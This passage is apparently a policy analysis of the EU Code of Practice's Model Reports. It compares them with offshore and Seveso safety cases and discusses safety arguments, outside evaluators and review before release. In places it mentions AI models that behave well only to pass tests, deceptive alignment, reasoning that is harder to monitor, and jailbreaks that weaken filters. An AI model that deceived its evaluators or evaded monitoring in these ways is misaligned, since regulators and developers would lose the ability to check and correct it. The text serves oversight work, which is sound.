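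Seveso III is less strict. Before a new plant starts up, the authority must examine the safety report and tell the operator its conclusions, and it can prohibit the plant from opening. But the directive has no separate step for accepting the report. Under *The Control of Major Accident Hazards Regulations 2015* (2015), a British operator must wait for the authority's conclusions before starting construction or operation.

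In practice, the distinction between examining a report and accepting it can be unclear. The Irish Health & Safety Authority's *Guidance to Inspectors on the Assessment of Safety Reports* (2017) gives inspectors criteria for accepting a Seveso report. Inspectors can reject a seriously deficient report and require a new one.

| Document | Who writes it | What it covers | What triggers it | What it must show | Who must accept it |
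|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Framework | AI developer | All the developer's models with systemic risk | Notification of the first such model; assessment at least every 12 months | How the developer manages risk, and why its criteria ensure that risks are acceptable | Nobody |
| Model Report | AI developer | Usually one model | Release in the EU; later changes that undermine the justification | Why the model's risks are acceptable | Nobody |
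| Offshore policy and management system | Operator or rig owner | The company's offshore operations | Sent with the report on major hazards | How the company controls major hazards | The authority assesses the system as part of that report |
| Offshore report on major hazards (safety case in Britain) | Operator or rig owner | Usually one installation | Start of operations; material changes; review at least every five years | That the company has identified the hazards and reduced the risk to an acceptable level | The authority, before operation |
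| Seveso safety report | Operator of an upper-tier site | One site | Construction, operation or a change in the dangerous substances held; review at least every five years | That the management system is in effect and the operator has taken the necessary measures | No formal acceptance, but the authority must examine it and give its conclusions before operation |

The Model Report most resembles the Seveso report. Both go to a regulator that does not have to accept them. But a chemical company must give the authority time to read its report before the plant opens, while a developer can deliver a Model Report on the day of release. The Code consists of commitments by signatories, so it does not require the AI Office to examine the reports it receives.

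A Seveso-style rule for AI would require the AI Office to give the developer its conclusions before a model is released. The Office would not need to certify the model as safe, but the developer would learn of any serious objection while it was still easy to act on.

The number of reports would not be a good reason to reject such a rule. The European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2025) counted 11,059 Seveso sites in the EU in 2022. About 43 per cent, or roughly 4,750, were upper-tier sites, which must have safety reports. If their operators spread the five-yearly reviews evenly, about 950 would fall due each year, shared among 27 countries. The Code's drafters expected at most 15 companies to write Model Reports. Even if each company released four models a year, the AI Office would receive 60 new reports, plus updates.

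Speed is a better reason. Officials can spend months on a plant that will run for decades, but a six-month wait could use up much of a model's commercial life. Any examination before release would have to be much faster than the offshore one, and would probably have to focus on the models with the greatest new capabilities.

Seveso authorities also inspect sites rather than relying on the report alone. Article 20 of the EU directive requires them to inspect a site's technical, organisational and managerial systems whether or not they have received a report. According to the European Commission, authorities inspected an average of 65 per cent of upper-tier sites at least once a year between 2019 and 2022, and scheduled visits to the others based on their hazards. An operator whose report describes a well-maintained alarm must therefore expect inspectors to test it.

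### A platform stays where it is

The comparison is weakest on where and how people use the technology. The operator of an offshore production platform knows where the platform will stand and what it will do, and can describe the weather and seabed conditions that limit safe operation and state the maximum number of people on board. In Britain, moving the platform to a new location counts as a material change, so the operator needs the regulator to accept a revised safety case. A developer knows much less about how people will use its model, and could not wait for a regulator to accept a revised report every time a customer built the model into a new product.

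Mobile drilling rigs are a better comparison, because they move from well to well. A rig's owner must identify the major hazards of every operation the rig can perform, which resembles the Code's focus on what a model can do. The company in charge of each well then sends the regulator a separate notification, normally 21 days before drilling starts, with an assessment of the risks at that well. The company cannot start drilling if the regulator objects.

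Offshore regulators handle general-purpose equipment in two steps, with a general safety case for the rig and a specific assessment for each job. The Code provides only the first. The AI Act's rules on particular uses, such as recruitment, provide part of the second, but someone using a chatbot to plan a cyberattack won't notify a regulator first. A Model Report therefore has to cover misuse, which a rig owner can mostly leave out of a safety case.

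Models also change faster than installations. In Britain, an offshore company must normally send the regulator a material revision to a safety case three months before it takes effect, and wait for acceptance. Under that rule, a developer that improved its model every month would always have about three versions waiting. The Code instead requires the developer to reassess the model before releasing a change and notify officials afterwards. This suits the pace of development better, but nobody outside the company has to check the reasoning before the release.

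Under the offshore directive, new knowledge or technology can count as a material change even if the company has not changed the equipment, much as a better testing method can make a Model Report out of date. But publishing a new jailbreak can weaken a model's safeguards for all its users at once, whereas a corroded valve on one platform does not weaken the valves on others.

A regulator can also order an oil platform to stop operating, but nobody can shut down every copy of a model once its developer has published the parameters. A mistake in the report on such a model may be impossible to correct, so the case for an outside check before release is stronger for these models than for a platform.

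Novelty alone is a weaker objection to using safety cases for AI. Britain has extended its offshore safety case regulations to carbon storage and offshore hydrogen production, which lack the long accident record of oil and gas. But the hazards of both are much easier to test than a loss of control over an AI model.

### One weak criterion, many reports

In a two-document system, if a criterion in the Framework is too loose, the developer will repeat the error in every Model Report that uses it. Each report can then be accurate and well reasoned but still reach the wrong conclusion.

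Suppose the company in the earlier filter example set its criterion at blocking 90 per cent of attempts, but a safe filter would have to block 99 per cent. The company releases six models, each with a filter that blocks 95 per cent. Its staff test each filter carefully, allow a margin and correctly report that it meets the criterion. Officials who checked only whether each report followed the Framework would find nothing wrong.

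A shared criterion also makes errors happen together. If six teams each set their own criterion, each with an independent 10 per cent chance of setting it too low, the chance that all six set it too low would be 0.1^6, or one in a million. If they shared one criterion with the same chance of being too low, that figure would be 10 per cent. The average number of faulty reports would be 0.6 in both cases, but with a shared criterion all six would be sound or all six would be faulty.

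Offshore companies can make this mistake too, since a bad company-wide procedure affects every platform. But they have two protections that developers lack. First, the law defines acceptable risk, so a company cannot choose a looser definition. Second, under Annex III of the European Union's offshore directive, the regulator assessing each report on major hazards must ensure that the operator has clearly explained its method, evaluation criteria and allowance for uncertainty. The regulator therefore sees a weak criterion again with each new installation.

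The Code's main protections are the developer's duty to justify its criteria and its yearly assessment of adequacy. The developer does both itself, so the people who chose the 90 per cent figure may later decide whether it is still adequate. Commitment 8 requires developers to assign someone to provide assurance about their risk management, which should help if that person is willing to question the figure.

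The shared criterion has an advantage for the AI Office, because persuading a company to replace 90 per cent with 99 would improve all of its later Model Reports. A small team would therefore benefit from starting with the Frameworks. In the February release example, officials would have more than ten weeks to question the criterion before the first report that relied on it.

However, correcting the Framework may not correct the reports a company has already written. Measure 7.6 does not list a stricter Framework among its examples of reasons to update a Model Report. The AI Office could argue that if a company now requires 99 per cent, it has reasonable grounds to doubt a justification based on 90. The company could reply that the model has not changed and that the new criterion applies only to future releases. The AI Office has the better argument, because the duty to update depends on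 whether the justification still holds. A company that has abandoned a criterion as too weak cannot reasonably keep relying on it for models that people are still using.

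## Does a Model Report have to contain a safety argument?

A Model Report must contain some argument, because Measure 7.2 requires a justification. But no measure expressly requires the developer to set out that argument step by step, or to state how confident it is in each step. In a safety case, the explicit steps and confidence levels help outsiders find mistakes in the argument.

### Six features of a safety case

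In the influential paper *Safety cases for frontier AI*, Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024) list four components of a safety case for an advanced model: a scope, an objective (what counts as safe enough), arguments and evidence. They also expect developers to explain how confident they are in each claim and to keep the case up to date. The table compares these six features with the measures in the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*.

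| Feature | In the Code | Where |
|---|---|---|
| Stated scope | Required | 7.1: the model's versions, expected uses and intended behaviour; 7.3: assumptions about its use |
| Top claim | Required | 7.2: the model's systemic risks are acceptable |
| Reasoning from evidence to claim | Partly required | 7.2: a "detailed justification"; 4.1: why the acceptance criteria are good enough |
| Evidence | Required | 7.3: test results, risk estimates and safeguards; 7.4: outside reports |
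| Treatment of doubt | Partly required | 7.2: safety margins and conditions that would defeat the justification; nothing on confidence in each step |
| Upkeep | Required after release | 7.6: updates when something undermines the justification |

The top claim covers more than the product customers see, because under the glossary "model" generally includes versions with few or no safeguards. A developer therefore cannot argue only that its filtered chatbot is safe and ignore the unfiltered version on its own servers.

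The Code lets developers start the Model Report later than safety engineers would like. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) criticise AI researchers for treating a safety case as something to write when a model is ready for release. They argue that aircraft are safe to fly because engineers made careful decisions throughout development, not because the test planes didn't crash. The Code partly meets this criticism, since developers must assess risks throughout a model's life and report safeguards such as filtering the training data. But they don't have to start the report during design, when a gap in the argument would be easiest to fix.

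### A worked argument about hacking

The earlier hacking example can show what the Code leaves open. The company's model scored 48, or 61 with the safety margin, which put it in a risk tier starting at 60. Its filter blocked 97 per cent of attacks, or 91 per cent after allowances, which met the criterion of 90. Suppose the company also has a second tier, starting at 80, for models it would not release with any of its current safeguards.

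A safety engineer could arrange the company's case as a tree, in which each claim rests on the reasoning and evidence beneath it:

- Top claim: the risk that this model enables large-scale cyberattacks is acceptable.
  - Capability claim: the model cannot carry out the attacks that define the second tier.
    - Reasoning: those attacks need the skills that the test measures, so a model well below 80 could not manage them.
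    - Evidence: the score of 48, the 13-point margin and an outside evaluator's results.
  - Filter claim: the filter stops enough of the attacks that the model could help with.
    - Reasoning: the testers were as skilled as real attackers and used the same methods.
    - Evidence: the filter blocked 970 of 1,000 attempts.
  - Theft claim: attackers cannot steal the model and run it without the filter.
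    - Reasoning: the company's defences would stop the thieves most likely to try.
    - Evidence: a list of security measures and an outside security review.

The Code requires some of these entries and not others.

| | Claim | Reasoning | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | Required (4.1) | In general terms, in the Framework (4.1) | Required (7.3, 7.4) |
| Filter | Required (7.3) | Partly: how the filter is robust enough against attack (7.3) | Required (7.3) |
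| Theft | Required (7.3) | Partly: how the defences meet the company's Security Goal, but not why that goal is high enough (7.3) | Required (7.3, 7.4) |

The evidence column is complete. The gaps are all in the reasoning, and the largest is in the reasoning for the capability claim. Appendix 3.1 requires developers to ensure that their evaluations have "external validity", meaning that the results fairly indicate how the model behaves outside the test. But Measure 7.3 does not list an explanation of external validity among the report's contents. The AI Office could therefore receive a full account of how the company ran and scored its hacking test without learning why a low score means that real attacks would fail.

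People who set out to write a safety case can also leave out the argument. Feakins and colleagues examined a safety case template for cyber risk by researchers at the UK AI Security Institute. One of its claims, that the system posed no risk of a novel cyberattack, rested on evidence with no argument connecting the two.

No measure expressly requires the company to check whether the three claims together are enough to support the top one, and here they are not. The filter's block rate counts single attempts, so the tree needs a fourth claim, that the company stops people who keep trying. A reader can spot this omission fairly easily in a tree, but could miss it in 200 pages of test results.

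The Code also does not address how sure the company is of each step. Suppose it is 90 per cent sure of each of its three original claims. If the doubts are independent, the chance that all three are true is 0.9^3, or about 73 per cent, which leaves about a one in four chance that at least one is false. Depending on how the doubts are connected, the chance that all three are true could be anywhere from 70 to 90 per cent. An executive who reads that each claim is "very likely" might not notice how likely it is that at least one is false.

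The safety margin only partly deals with this. It works well for doubt about the size of a number, such as how many more points a better tester would have got out of the model, but badly when the test might measure the wrong thing. If the test consists of puzzles with known solutions, and attackers want to find undiscovered flaws in hospital networks, adding 13 points does not make the score a better guide to what those attackers could do.

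### Conditions that would defeat the argument

In safety engineering, a "defeater" is a fact or doubt that would undermine a step in an argument. Buhl and colleagues explain that developers can rarely prove a safety claim and can usually only give reasons to believe it, which a defeater may override.

Measure 7.2 comes close to this idea with its list of foreseeable conditions under which the justification "would no longer hold". The company in the example might list these:

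- Customers connect the model to a new tool that raises its hacking score by 20 points, which would put it in the second tier.
- Someone publishes a way past the filter that works on most requests.
- Someone steals the model's parameters.

Each condition defeats a different claim in the tree. A developer that had never separated its claims would find such a list hard to write, so this duty pushes developers towards an explicit argument more than most other duties do.

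Some conditions can be exact. The company needs the filter's block rate to be at least 90 per cent after subtracting six percentage points from the measured rate, so its justification fails if the measured rate drops below 96 per cent. Buhl and colleagues recommend that developers track figures like this after release. They also sketch a safety case that allows for a year of expected improvements in tools and prompts. The developer must write a new case when that allowance runs out.

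But a company has a reason to word these conditions vaguely, since it is expected to update the report whenever one of them is met. A condition such as "the filter becomes materially less effective" leaves the company to decide whether it has been met. The AI Office could ask what measurement would show that it has.

These conditions also differ from defeaters, because "no longer hold" implies that the justification holds today, whereas a defeater may already be true. For instance, the test's answers might have been in the model's training data, which would make the score meaningless from the start. Internal validity, another of the Code's standards for evaluations, should lead testers to check for this. But the developer does not have to list such doubts in its Model Report or explain how it ruled them out.

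### Two readings of "detailed justification"

The reasoning missing from the second table might still be mandatory, because Measure 7.2 requires a "detailed justification" of why the risks are acceptable. The glossary does not define the phrase. A strict reading would require a structured argument like the tree, while a loose one would let the developer present its test results, point to the criteria in its Framework and conclude that the model meets them.

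The drafting history favours the loose reading. The second draft required "a clear chain of reasoning", and the final text does not. The drafters also knew how to ask for more, since at least one of them knew the idea of a safety case well. Markus Anderljung, a vice-chair of the working group on governance, co-wrote the safety case paper with Buhl, and it came out a month before the first draft of the Code.

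A developer could add that it has already justified its criteria in the Framework and only needs to apply them in the Model Report. CSET similarly describes the report as an account of how a model complies with the Framework. But Buhl and colleagues say a safety case must also explain why following the developer's framework keeps risk acceptable. The Framework and Model Report could together show compliance and explain why it keeps risk acceptable, if the Framework's general explanation fits the specific model in the report.

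The structure of Commitment 7 favours the strict reading. Measure 7.3 already requires the test results, so if results and a conclusion were enough for Measure 7.2, the "detailed justification" would add only one sentence to the report. Under the principle of *effet utile*, EU lawyers try to avoid interpretations that leave a provision with no practical effect. The European Commission study of Commitment 8 applies this principle, which would also suit Measure 7.2.

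The rules on late reports also suggest that a Model Report must contain a safety argument. An interim report must include the justification but not necessarily the test results, so the justification has to make sense without them. The developer must also list the conditions under which its justification would fail, which it can do only if the justification gives reasons for its conclusion.

Under recital (i), signatories agree to interpret every measure in light of the objective of assessing and mitigating systemic risks. A report that gives only its conclusion does little for that objective, because readers can't tell whether the company has overlooked a risk. But the recital does not justify requiring a diagram of the argument, since a company can explain its reasoning in prose. The company could also fairly object that drawing a diagram for every minor risk would take staff away from testing.

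The best interpretation is therefore stricter than the loose reading. It requires the developer to explain why its evidence supports its conclusion, but lets it choose the format. A developer could comply with three pages on why the hacking test predicts real attacks and why blocking 90 per cent of attempts is enough, but not with a table of scores followed by "the risk is therefore acceptable". The case for a duty to state confidence in each step is weaker, because only the word "detailed" supports it.

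The AI Office could settle the matter, since recital (i) also ties the chapter's interpretation to the Office's guidance. The European Commission has published guidelines on key concepts for general-purpose models, and the AI Office chairs a taskforce of signatories meant to keep the Code's application coherent. Neither appears to have explained what a "detailed justification" involves. The lead drafters urged the Office, in their statement on the final text, to keep adding guidance on how to comply.

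The AI Act itself is similarly uncertain. In the Institute for Law & AI's *Announcing the Cambridge Commentary on EU General-Purpose AI Law* (2026), the commentary's general editor, Christoph Winter, says that many of the Act's most consequential provisions have more than one reasonable interpretation. Companies can choose their own interpretation until officials settle on one. In *Regulating AI Agents*, Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) warn that such wide discretion could weaken the limits on AI agents, which carry out complex tasks with little human supervision.

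### Should developers have to spell out the argument?

Buhl and colleagues argue that writing an argument down exposes flaws that people miss when they only think it through. With a written argument, people can also see what follows when the evidence changes. If someone breaks the filter in the hacking example, officials can see at once that the filter claim has failed and that the capability claim still holds. People who disagree can also use the written argument to find out whether they disagree about the test, the threshold or the inference between them.

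They also think safety cases suit the AI industry. Regulators do not know enough to write detailed rules that would stay useful for long, while developers know their own models and have the resources to do the paperwork. A safety case lets the developer choose its methods but requires it to show that they are enough.

Feakins and colleagues accept the goal but want AI companies to borrow more from safety engineering. They diagram a sample argument in Goal Structuring Notation, a standard way of drawing safety cases that was used for about three-quarters of British military aircraft by 2014. The diagram covers weapons-related capabilities and deceptive alignment, in which a model only appears to share its developers' aims. Under each danger, they list controls for development, release and afterwards.

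Explicit safety arguments have drawbacks, and their benefits are uncertain. Buhl and colleagues concede that there is little empirical evidence that safety cases work, although most practitioners consider them effective. Critics in other industries have long warned that safety cases create false confidence. Safety engineers use the term "paper safety" for a case that staff write to satisfy a procedure after everyone has decided that the system is safe.

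AI researchers have raised similar objections. Ryan Greenblatt argues that safety cases have bad "epistemic effects", meaning they harm people's thinking, and that developers should focus on collecting evidence. Bowen and colleagues object that a developer could stop testing as soon as it had one convincing case. Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper safety case gathers evidence throughout a system's life, and that military engineers keep reassessing equipment until it is retired.

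That reply answers Bowen's objection better than it answers Greenblatt's. An employee whose job is to argue that a model is safe will tend to look for reasons why it is, however long the work goes on. But developers already have that job under Measure 7.2, which calls for them to explain why the risks are acceptable. Making them show each step would add little bias, and would make the bias easier for an independent reader to notice.

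A more direct remedy would be to also require the evidence against the conclusion. Some AI researchers have proposed that reviewers read the safety case alongside a "risk case", which argues that the system is dangerous. Feakins and colleagues object that the inventors of risk cases meant them to replace safety cases, and that Britain's Ministry of Defence considered and rejected them. But if the ministry rejected them as a replacement, its decision is weak evidence against using both.

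Buhl and colleagues want developers to start writing safety cases now, because practice will improve the methods, but they advise decision-makers not to rely on safety cases until the methods are more robust. The AI Office could follow that advice by asking for explicit arguments in Model Reports and using them to find weak reasoning, rather than treating them as proof that a model is safe.

### A public list of choices

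In November 2026, Martino Lena proposed a different way to expose the reasoning. The AI Office would keep a public taxonomy of the points in a model's life where developers have to make value judgements, from identifying risks to monitoring the model after release. For each point, developers would state their decision and the principles behind it. The Office would not prescribe the decisions, but it could compare them across companies and question companies whose decisions consistently differed from the rest.

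One of Martino Lena's examples is how OpenAI scored refusals when testing what GPT-6 Astra could do. The model sometimes declined a dangerous task, so it was unclear whether it could have completed it. OpenAI counted these refusals as successes because it preferred to overestimate the model's abilities than to miss one. Martino Lena considers the choice defensible, but notes that OpenAI was not required to identify it as a value judgement and that its published account does not distinguish it from the technical decisions.

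Such a choice can decide whether a company releases a model. Suppose the model in the hacking example refused 20 of the test's 100 tasks. If the company counts the refusals as failures, the score is 48, or 61 with the margin. If it counts them as successes, the score is 68, or 81 with the margin, which puts the model in the second tier and stops the release. Measure 7.3 requires the company to describe how it scored the test, so officials should learn which rule it used, but not necessarily that the other rule would have reversed the decision.

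The taxonomy would work best as a supplement to an explicit argument. It would give the AI Office the same kinds of information from every developer, which a free-form justification cannot do. But a developer could disclose a choice without defending it, and a fixed list would miss choices that nobody had thought of when the Office wrote it. The records developers keep under Measure 10.1 already cover their key decisions and their reasons for relying on particular methods. Moving the most important records into the Model Report would achieve much of what Martino Lena wants.

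### Can the tests support the conclusions?

Even a well-constructed argument fails if the tests it relies on are poor, and research from 2026 gives several reasons to doubt those tests. In *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence*, Emmerson, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026) grouped 19 public benchmarks under the Code's four specified risks and ran them on 18 models. They also reworded the harmful requests without changing what was being requested, and simulated different settings in which people might use the models. Scoring each model on its worst results instead of its average lowered the scores by 14 to 37 points.

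The 97 per cent in the company's argument could be an average of very different results. Suppose its testers tried ten kinds of attack, 100 times each, and the filter blocked 99 attempts of each of the first nine kinds but only 79 of the tenth. That makes 970 out of 1,000. A sensible attacker would use the tenth kind, against which the filter blocks 79 per cent of attempts, or 73 per cent after the same allowances, which is far below the company's criterion. Developers must report all relevant results, so the figure of 79 should appear somewhere in the Model Report, but they may base the decision on the average.

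According to GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act*, companies' evaluations of biological risk are also hard to compare because their methods, baselines and reporting formats differ. Companies have focused on ordinary public release and given less consistent attention to other arrangements, such as trusted access programmes for selected users. If those users get a version with weaker filters, evidence about the public version does not support a claim about theirs.

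How well a test can support a safety argument also depends on the kind of argument. The simplest kind, which Buhl and colleagues call an inability argument, is that the model is not capable enough to cause serious harm. Tests can support this fairly well if skilled testers try hard and the model still fails by a wide margin. But Buhl and colleagues expect inability arguments to stop working as models improve. The company in the example can no longer make part of its inability argument, so its safety argument depends heavily on the filter.

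A developer might then argue that its model could cause serious harm but reliably will not, which Buhl and colleagues call a trustworthiness argument. In 2024 they found no well-established methods for supporting one, partly because a model might behave well only to pass its tests. Appendix 3.2 requires developers to use state-of-the-art techniques to minimise the risk of such deception, but those techniques may not be good enough.

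OpenAI has already relied on something close to a trustworthiness argument. According to Martino Lena, the company reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning had become harder to monitor, but released the model and treated its underlying alignment as the main safeguard. OpenAI also said it would not accept any further loss of monitorability. If a developer made the same argument in a Model Report, the AI Office would need to know what evidence of alignment remained once monitoring was less reliable, and why the developer considered that evidence enough.

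## Who checks the justification before release?

Outside testers normally have to examine a model with systemic risk before it reaches the EU market, but nobody outside the company has to examine the developer's argument that the remaining risk is acceptable. The people who wrote the argument may be the only ones who check it, and they are badly placed to find its flaws. They usually believe the model is safe before they start writing, and confirmation bias leads them to notice evidence for that belief more readily than evidence against it.

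### The Nimrod safety case

On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft caught fire in mid-air over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave, then a barrister, led the official inquiry. In *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (2017), he explained that an exposed hot pipe had ignited leaked fuel.

The Nimrod already had a safety case. It took nearly four years to produce, until March 2005, and cost more than £400,000, according to extracts from the inquiry's report, *The Nimrod Review* (2009), in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of deviance*. The report concluded that a careful safety case would have identified the fire risks and prevented the loss; Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review* reproduces the passage.

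The defence company BAE Systems had left 40 per cent of the hazards "open" and 30 per cent "unclassified", according to the review's summary, as reprinted in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*. Those involved widely assumed the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years, so writing the safety case became a paperwork exercise.

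A sceptical reader could have asked why so many hazards were still open, or how much 30 years without a catastrophic fire proved. A fleet with a 2 per cent chance of such a fire each year has a 55 per cent chance of going 30 years without one (0.98^30). AI developers could make the same mistake after releasing several models without a disaster. Their record would be even weaker evidence, because each new model can do things that the earlier ones could not.

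BAE Systems and a Ministry of Defence team drew up the Nimrod safety case with the technology company QinetiQ as independent adviser, according to the extract in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *The Nimrod Review*. The safety case was still full of errors, so appointing an independent adviser is not enough by itself.

The government accepted 80 of the review's 84 recommendations. In his statement *Nimrod Review* (2009), Haddon-Cave particularly welcomed a new independent airworthiness authority and a new approach to safety cases.

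### What outside testers must get

Appendix 3.5 of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* requires developers to have independent external evaluators test the model for each systemic risk, in addition to testing by their own staff. Developers are exempt only if the model is "similarly safe or safer" or if their early search found no qualified evaluators. The external tests are part of the risk assessment that developers must finish before release.

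Appendix 3.4 applies to both internal and external testers. Developers must give them:

- adequate access to the model, which may include its internal computations, its chain of thought and the version with the fewest safeguards;
- information such as past test results and relevant training data;
- enough time to design, run and analyse the tests, with 20 business days as an example that suits most risks and methods;
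- enough computing power, staff and engineering support, including to fix bugs or refusals that make the model look less capable than it is.

In the earlier example of a release on 1 February 2027, outside testers would need to start by 4 January to get their 20 business days. The Code suggests keeping a public call for testers open for 20 business days, so a company that had to find testers this way would need to publish the call by early December. That schedule would leave no time to choose between applicants or fix anything the tests uncovered.

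The access rules are flexible because they depend on the words "adequate" and "as appropriate". A developer could limit testers to prompting the finished product and argue that this was enough for the risk in question. Those testers might see the model refuse a dangerous task without learning whether it was capable of the task. The developer has to describe the testers' access in its Model Report or arrange for the testers to describe it directly to the AI Office. Officials should prefer to hear from the testers, who have less reason to exaggerate the access they had.

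Developers can choose and pay their own external evaluators. The Code's glossary defines an evaluator as independent if it has no financial, operational or management dependence on the developer and is free to reach its own conclusions. An ordinary fee presumably doesn't count as dependence, because the Code expects developers to "procure" evaluators. But a small firm that earns 60 per cent of its income from one developer has a strong reason not to upset it, and the Code sets no limit on that share. In the Model Report, the developer must explain its choice of evaluator using the qualification criteria (expertise, information security and confidentiality), but the Code does not expressly require it to explain why the evaluator is independent.

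The AI Office is trying to make the standard more precise. At a workshop in July 2026, it proposed a system for scoring evaluators on their qualifications and independence, according to the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*. Experts from 19 organisations took part and suggested clarifications, including to the criteria for financial and management independence. The report, published that October, gives the Office's current views, which may change.

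Outside testers also have less protection before release than after it. Under Measure 3.5, developers must give some independent evaluators free access to models on the market. Developers cannot retaliate against evaluators who follow certain rules, and normally cannot delay publication of their findings by more than 30 business days. Appendix 3.5 does not give these guarantees to testers who work before release. They can decide whether to publish, but only within the confidentiality agreements they have signed.

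### Who checks inside the company

Measure 8.1 divides responsibility for systemic risk into four roles. A company that follows an arrangement like the one below, as appropriate for its risks, is presumed to comply with the Code, but it can choose a different one. The last column applies the roles to the earlier hacking example, in which a model scored 48 and the company added a safety margin of 13 points.

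| Role | Who might hold it | In the hacking example |
|---|---|---|
| Ownership | Head of Research or Head of Product | Manages the risk and gets the filter built |
| Support and monitoring | Chief Risk Officer, who cannot also run research or products | Conducts the risk assessment and questions the 13-point margin |
| Assurance | Head of Internal Audit | Tells the board whether the company's way of setting margins is adequate |
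| Oversight | A committee of the board | Supervises the whole process |

This arrangement gives some protection against a Nimrod-style failure, because a Chief Risk Officer who doesn't run product development has less to lose from a delayed launch. Under Measure 8.3, developers must also promote a healthy risk culture, and one of the suggested signs is that staff can openly challenge decisions about systemic risk.

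The assurance role comes closest to a second opinion on the justification, but it may never involve reviewing an individual Model Report. It covers the adequacy of the company's "processes and measures", and the Code does not tie it to a release. In June, an auditor could approve the company's method for setting margins without ever seeing how staff applied it to the model released in February.

External assurance is optional in practice. Developers must arrange it "as appropriate", and Measure 8.1's list of who may hold responsibilities includes outside auditors only "if available". The AI Office could still argue that external assurance is sometimes mandatory, because the Code defines "appropriate" partly by what is necessary. That argument would be strongest against a company that has no internal auditors and whose models are close to its highest risk tier.

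Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025) say in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* that researchers have given little attention to how AI companies should organise these internal checks. The European Commission study of Commitment 8, published in October 2026, concentrates on Measure 8.1 because it finds that measure most in need of clarification. Its checklist may help companies separate the four roles, but its recommendations cannot make optional outside assurance mandatory. The AI Office does not appear to have published a companion study on who should review the justification in a Model Report. The closest is the workshop report on evaluators, but it concerns the people who test models.

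### Testing the model and reviewing the argument

The company in the hacking example needs several things to be true before it can call the risk acceptable. The Code requires an outside check on only some of them.

| Step in the argument | Outside check required before release |
|---|---|
| The model scores 48 on the hacking test | Independent evaluators test the model |
| The filter blocks 97 per cent of attacks | Probably the same evaluators, since Appendix 3 also covers tests of safeguards |
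| Thieves cannot steal the model | An outside security review, if the company lacks the expertise |
| A margin of 13 points is wide enough | None |
| A filter that blocks 90 per cent of attacks is good enough | None |
| The remaining risk is therefore acceptable | None |

Good outside testing cannot make up for the missing checks. Suppose an independent evaluator uses better tools and gets a score of 70. Adding the company's full margin of 13 points gives 83, which puts the model in the second tier, starting at 80, and stops the release. But five of those points are for under-elicitation, and managers could argue that such a skilled evaluator has already elicited everything the model can do. Without those points, the score is 78, and the company can release the model if its filter is good enough.

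Managers might be right, but attackers with several months might do better than an evaluator who had 20 days. The decision depends on which view is correct, and the evaluator has no say in it. The evaluator may not even know about the argument, because Appendix 3.4 does not list the developer's draft justification among the information for testers.

An evaluator could criticise the developer's conclusion in a report of its own, which Measure 7.4 would normally require the developer to include in the Model Report. But the measure covers only "available" reports, and no provision requires an evaluator to write one or to comment on the decision. The AI Office should at least learn of the disagreement from the developer's account of its decision, though perhaps not until the day of release.

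The first draft of the Code would have required a review of the results in every report, with an outside reviewer for more severe risks. In the hacking example, that reviewer could have questioned the missing five points before anyone used the model.

### Outside testing in 2026

Developers still have a lot of control over who sees a model before release. Martino Lena reports that Anthropic did not give the UK AI Security Institute access to its Mythos 5.1 model before release. A few days later, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed to embedding outside evaluators in the company. Lena accepts that both decisions could have been made in good faith, but argues that regulators should not have to rely on it.

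The Mythos case shows that a company can end a government institute's access to its models, even if the institute has relevant expertise. The case is not evidence that Anthropic broke the Code, which lets a company choose any qualified independent evaluator.

GovAI also finds limited visibility into how developers escalate and respond to findings about biological risk, before and after release. An evaluator could therefore discover a serious problem, and officials might be unable to tell whether the people who approved the model were told.

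Embedded evaluation could help with both problems. The European Commission's *Call for participants*, published on 27 November 2026, describes it as giving independent evaluators employee-like access to a company's models, systems, staff and documents over an extended period. The evaluators could read the memo behind a decision and ask its author why the margin had shrunk. According to Martino Lena, Hungary has proposed going further by placing EU safety teams inside the leading AI companies.

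The AI Office has not settled how embedded evaluation should work. It will hold a workshop in January 2027 on questions such as how long evaluators should stay, whether they should see models that only staff use, and when a company may redact or delay their findings. The Office also raises the possibility of rotating evaluators and imposing cooling-off periods. These safeguards would address a weakness of the method, because evaluators who work beside a company's staff for a year may come to share their assumptions.

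Developers do not currently have to accept embedded evaluators. The AI Office might eventually argue that they do, since Measure 3.2 requires state-of-the-art evaluations. Developers could reply that the measure concerns the quality of the tests and does not give testers a right to see internal documents.

### Security, cost and a shortage of testers

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for leading AI developers, accepts that outside assessments can help confirm safety claims and add independence and expertise. But it supports them "where appropriate" and wants them to be secure and fit for purpose.

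The security concern is legitimate, because outside testers may need a version of the model without safeguards, and that version could leak. Appendix 3.4 requires developers to protect the model during testing, but it does not list the risk of a leak as a reason to do without outside testers.

Developers also warned during the drafting that there were too few qualified assessors, and a rough calculation supports them. If 15 companies each released four models a year, and outsiders tested every model for the four specified risks, they would have to carry out 240 evaluations a year. The AI Office selected 20 organisations for its July workshop. If those organisations split the work equally, each would do 12 evaluations. At 20 business days per evaluation, that is 240 business days, or about a year's work for one team at each organisation. The actual workload should be smaller, because some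 models will be exempt and one organisation can run several teams.

These objections are weaker against a review of the argument. A reviewer would need the Model Report but not the model, so there would be no unprotected copy of the model to steal. The report contains secrets, such as the company's defences and plans, but reviewers could read it on the company's premises. The review would also be fairly cheap. Three experts each spending ten days on a report at €2,000 a day would cost €60,000.

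The larger cost would be delay. If a model earned €200 million a month, holding it back two weeks for review would postpone roughly €100 million in revenue. A company could avoid most of the delay by giving reviewers a draft while the outside tests were still running. The reviewers could question the margin and the criteria first, then check the final results in the last few days before release.

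## What can the AI Office do with a Model Report?

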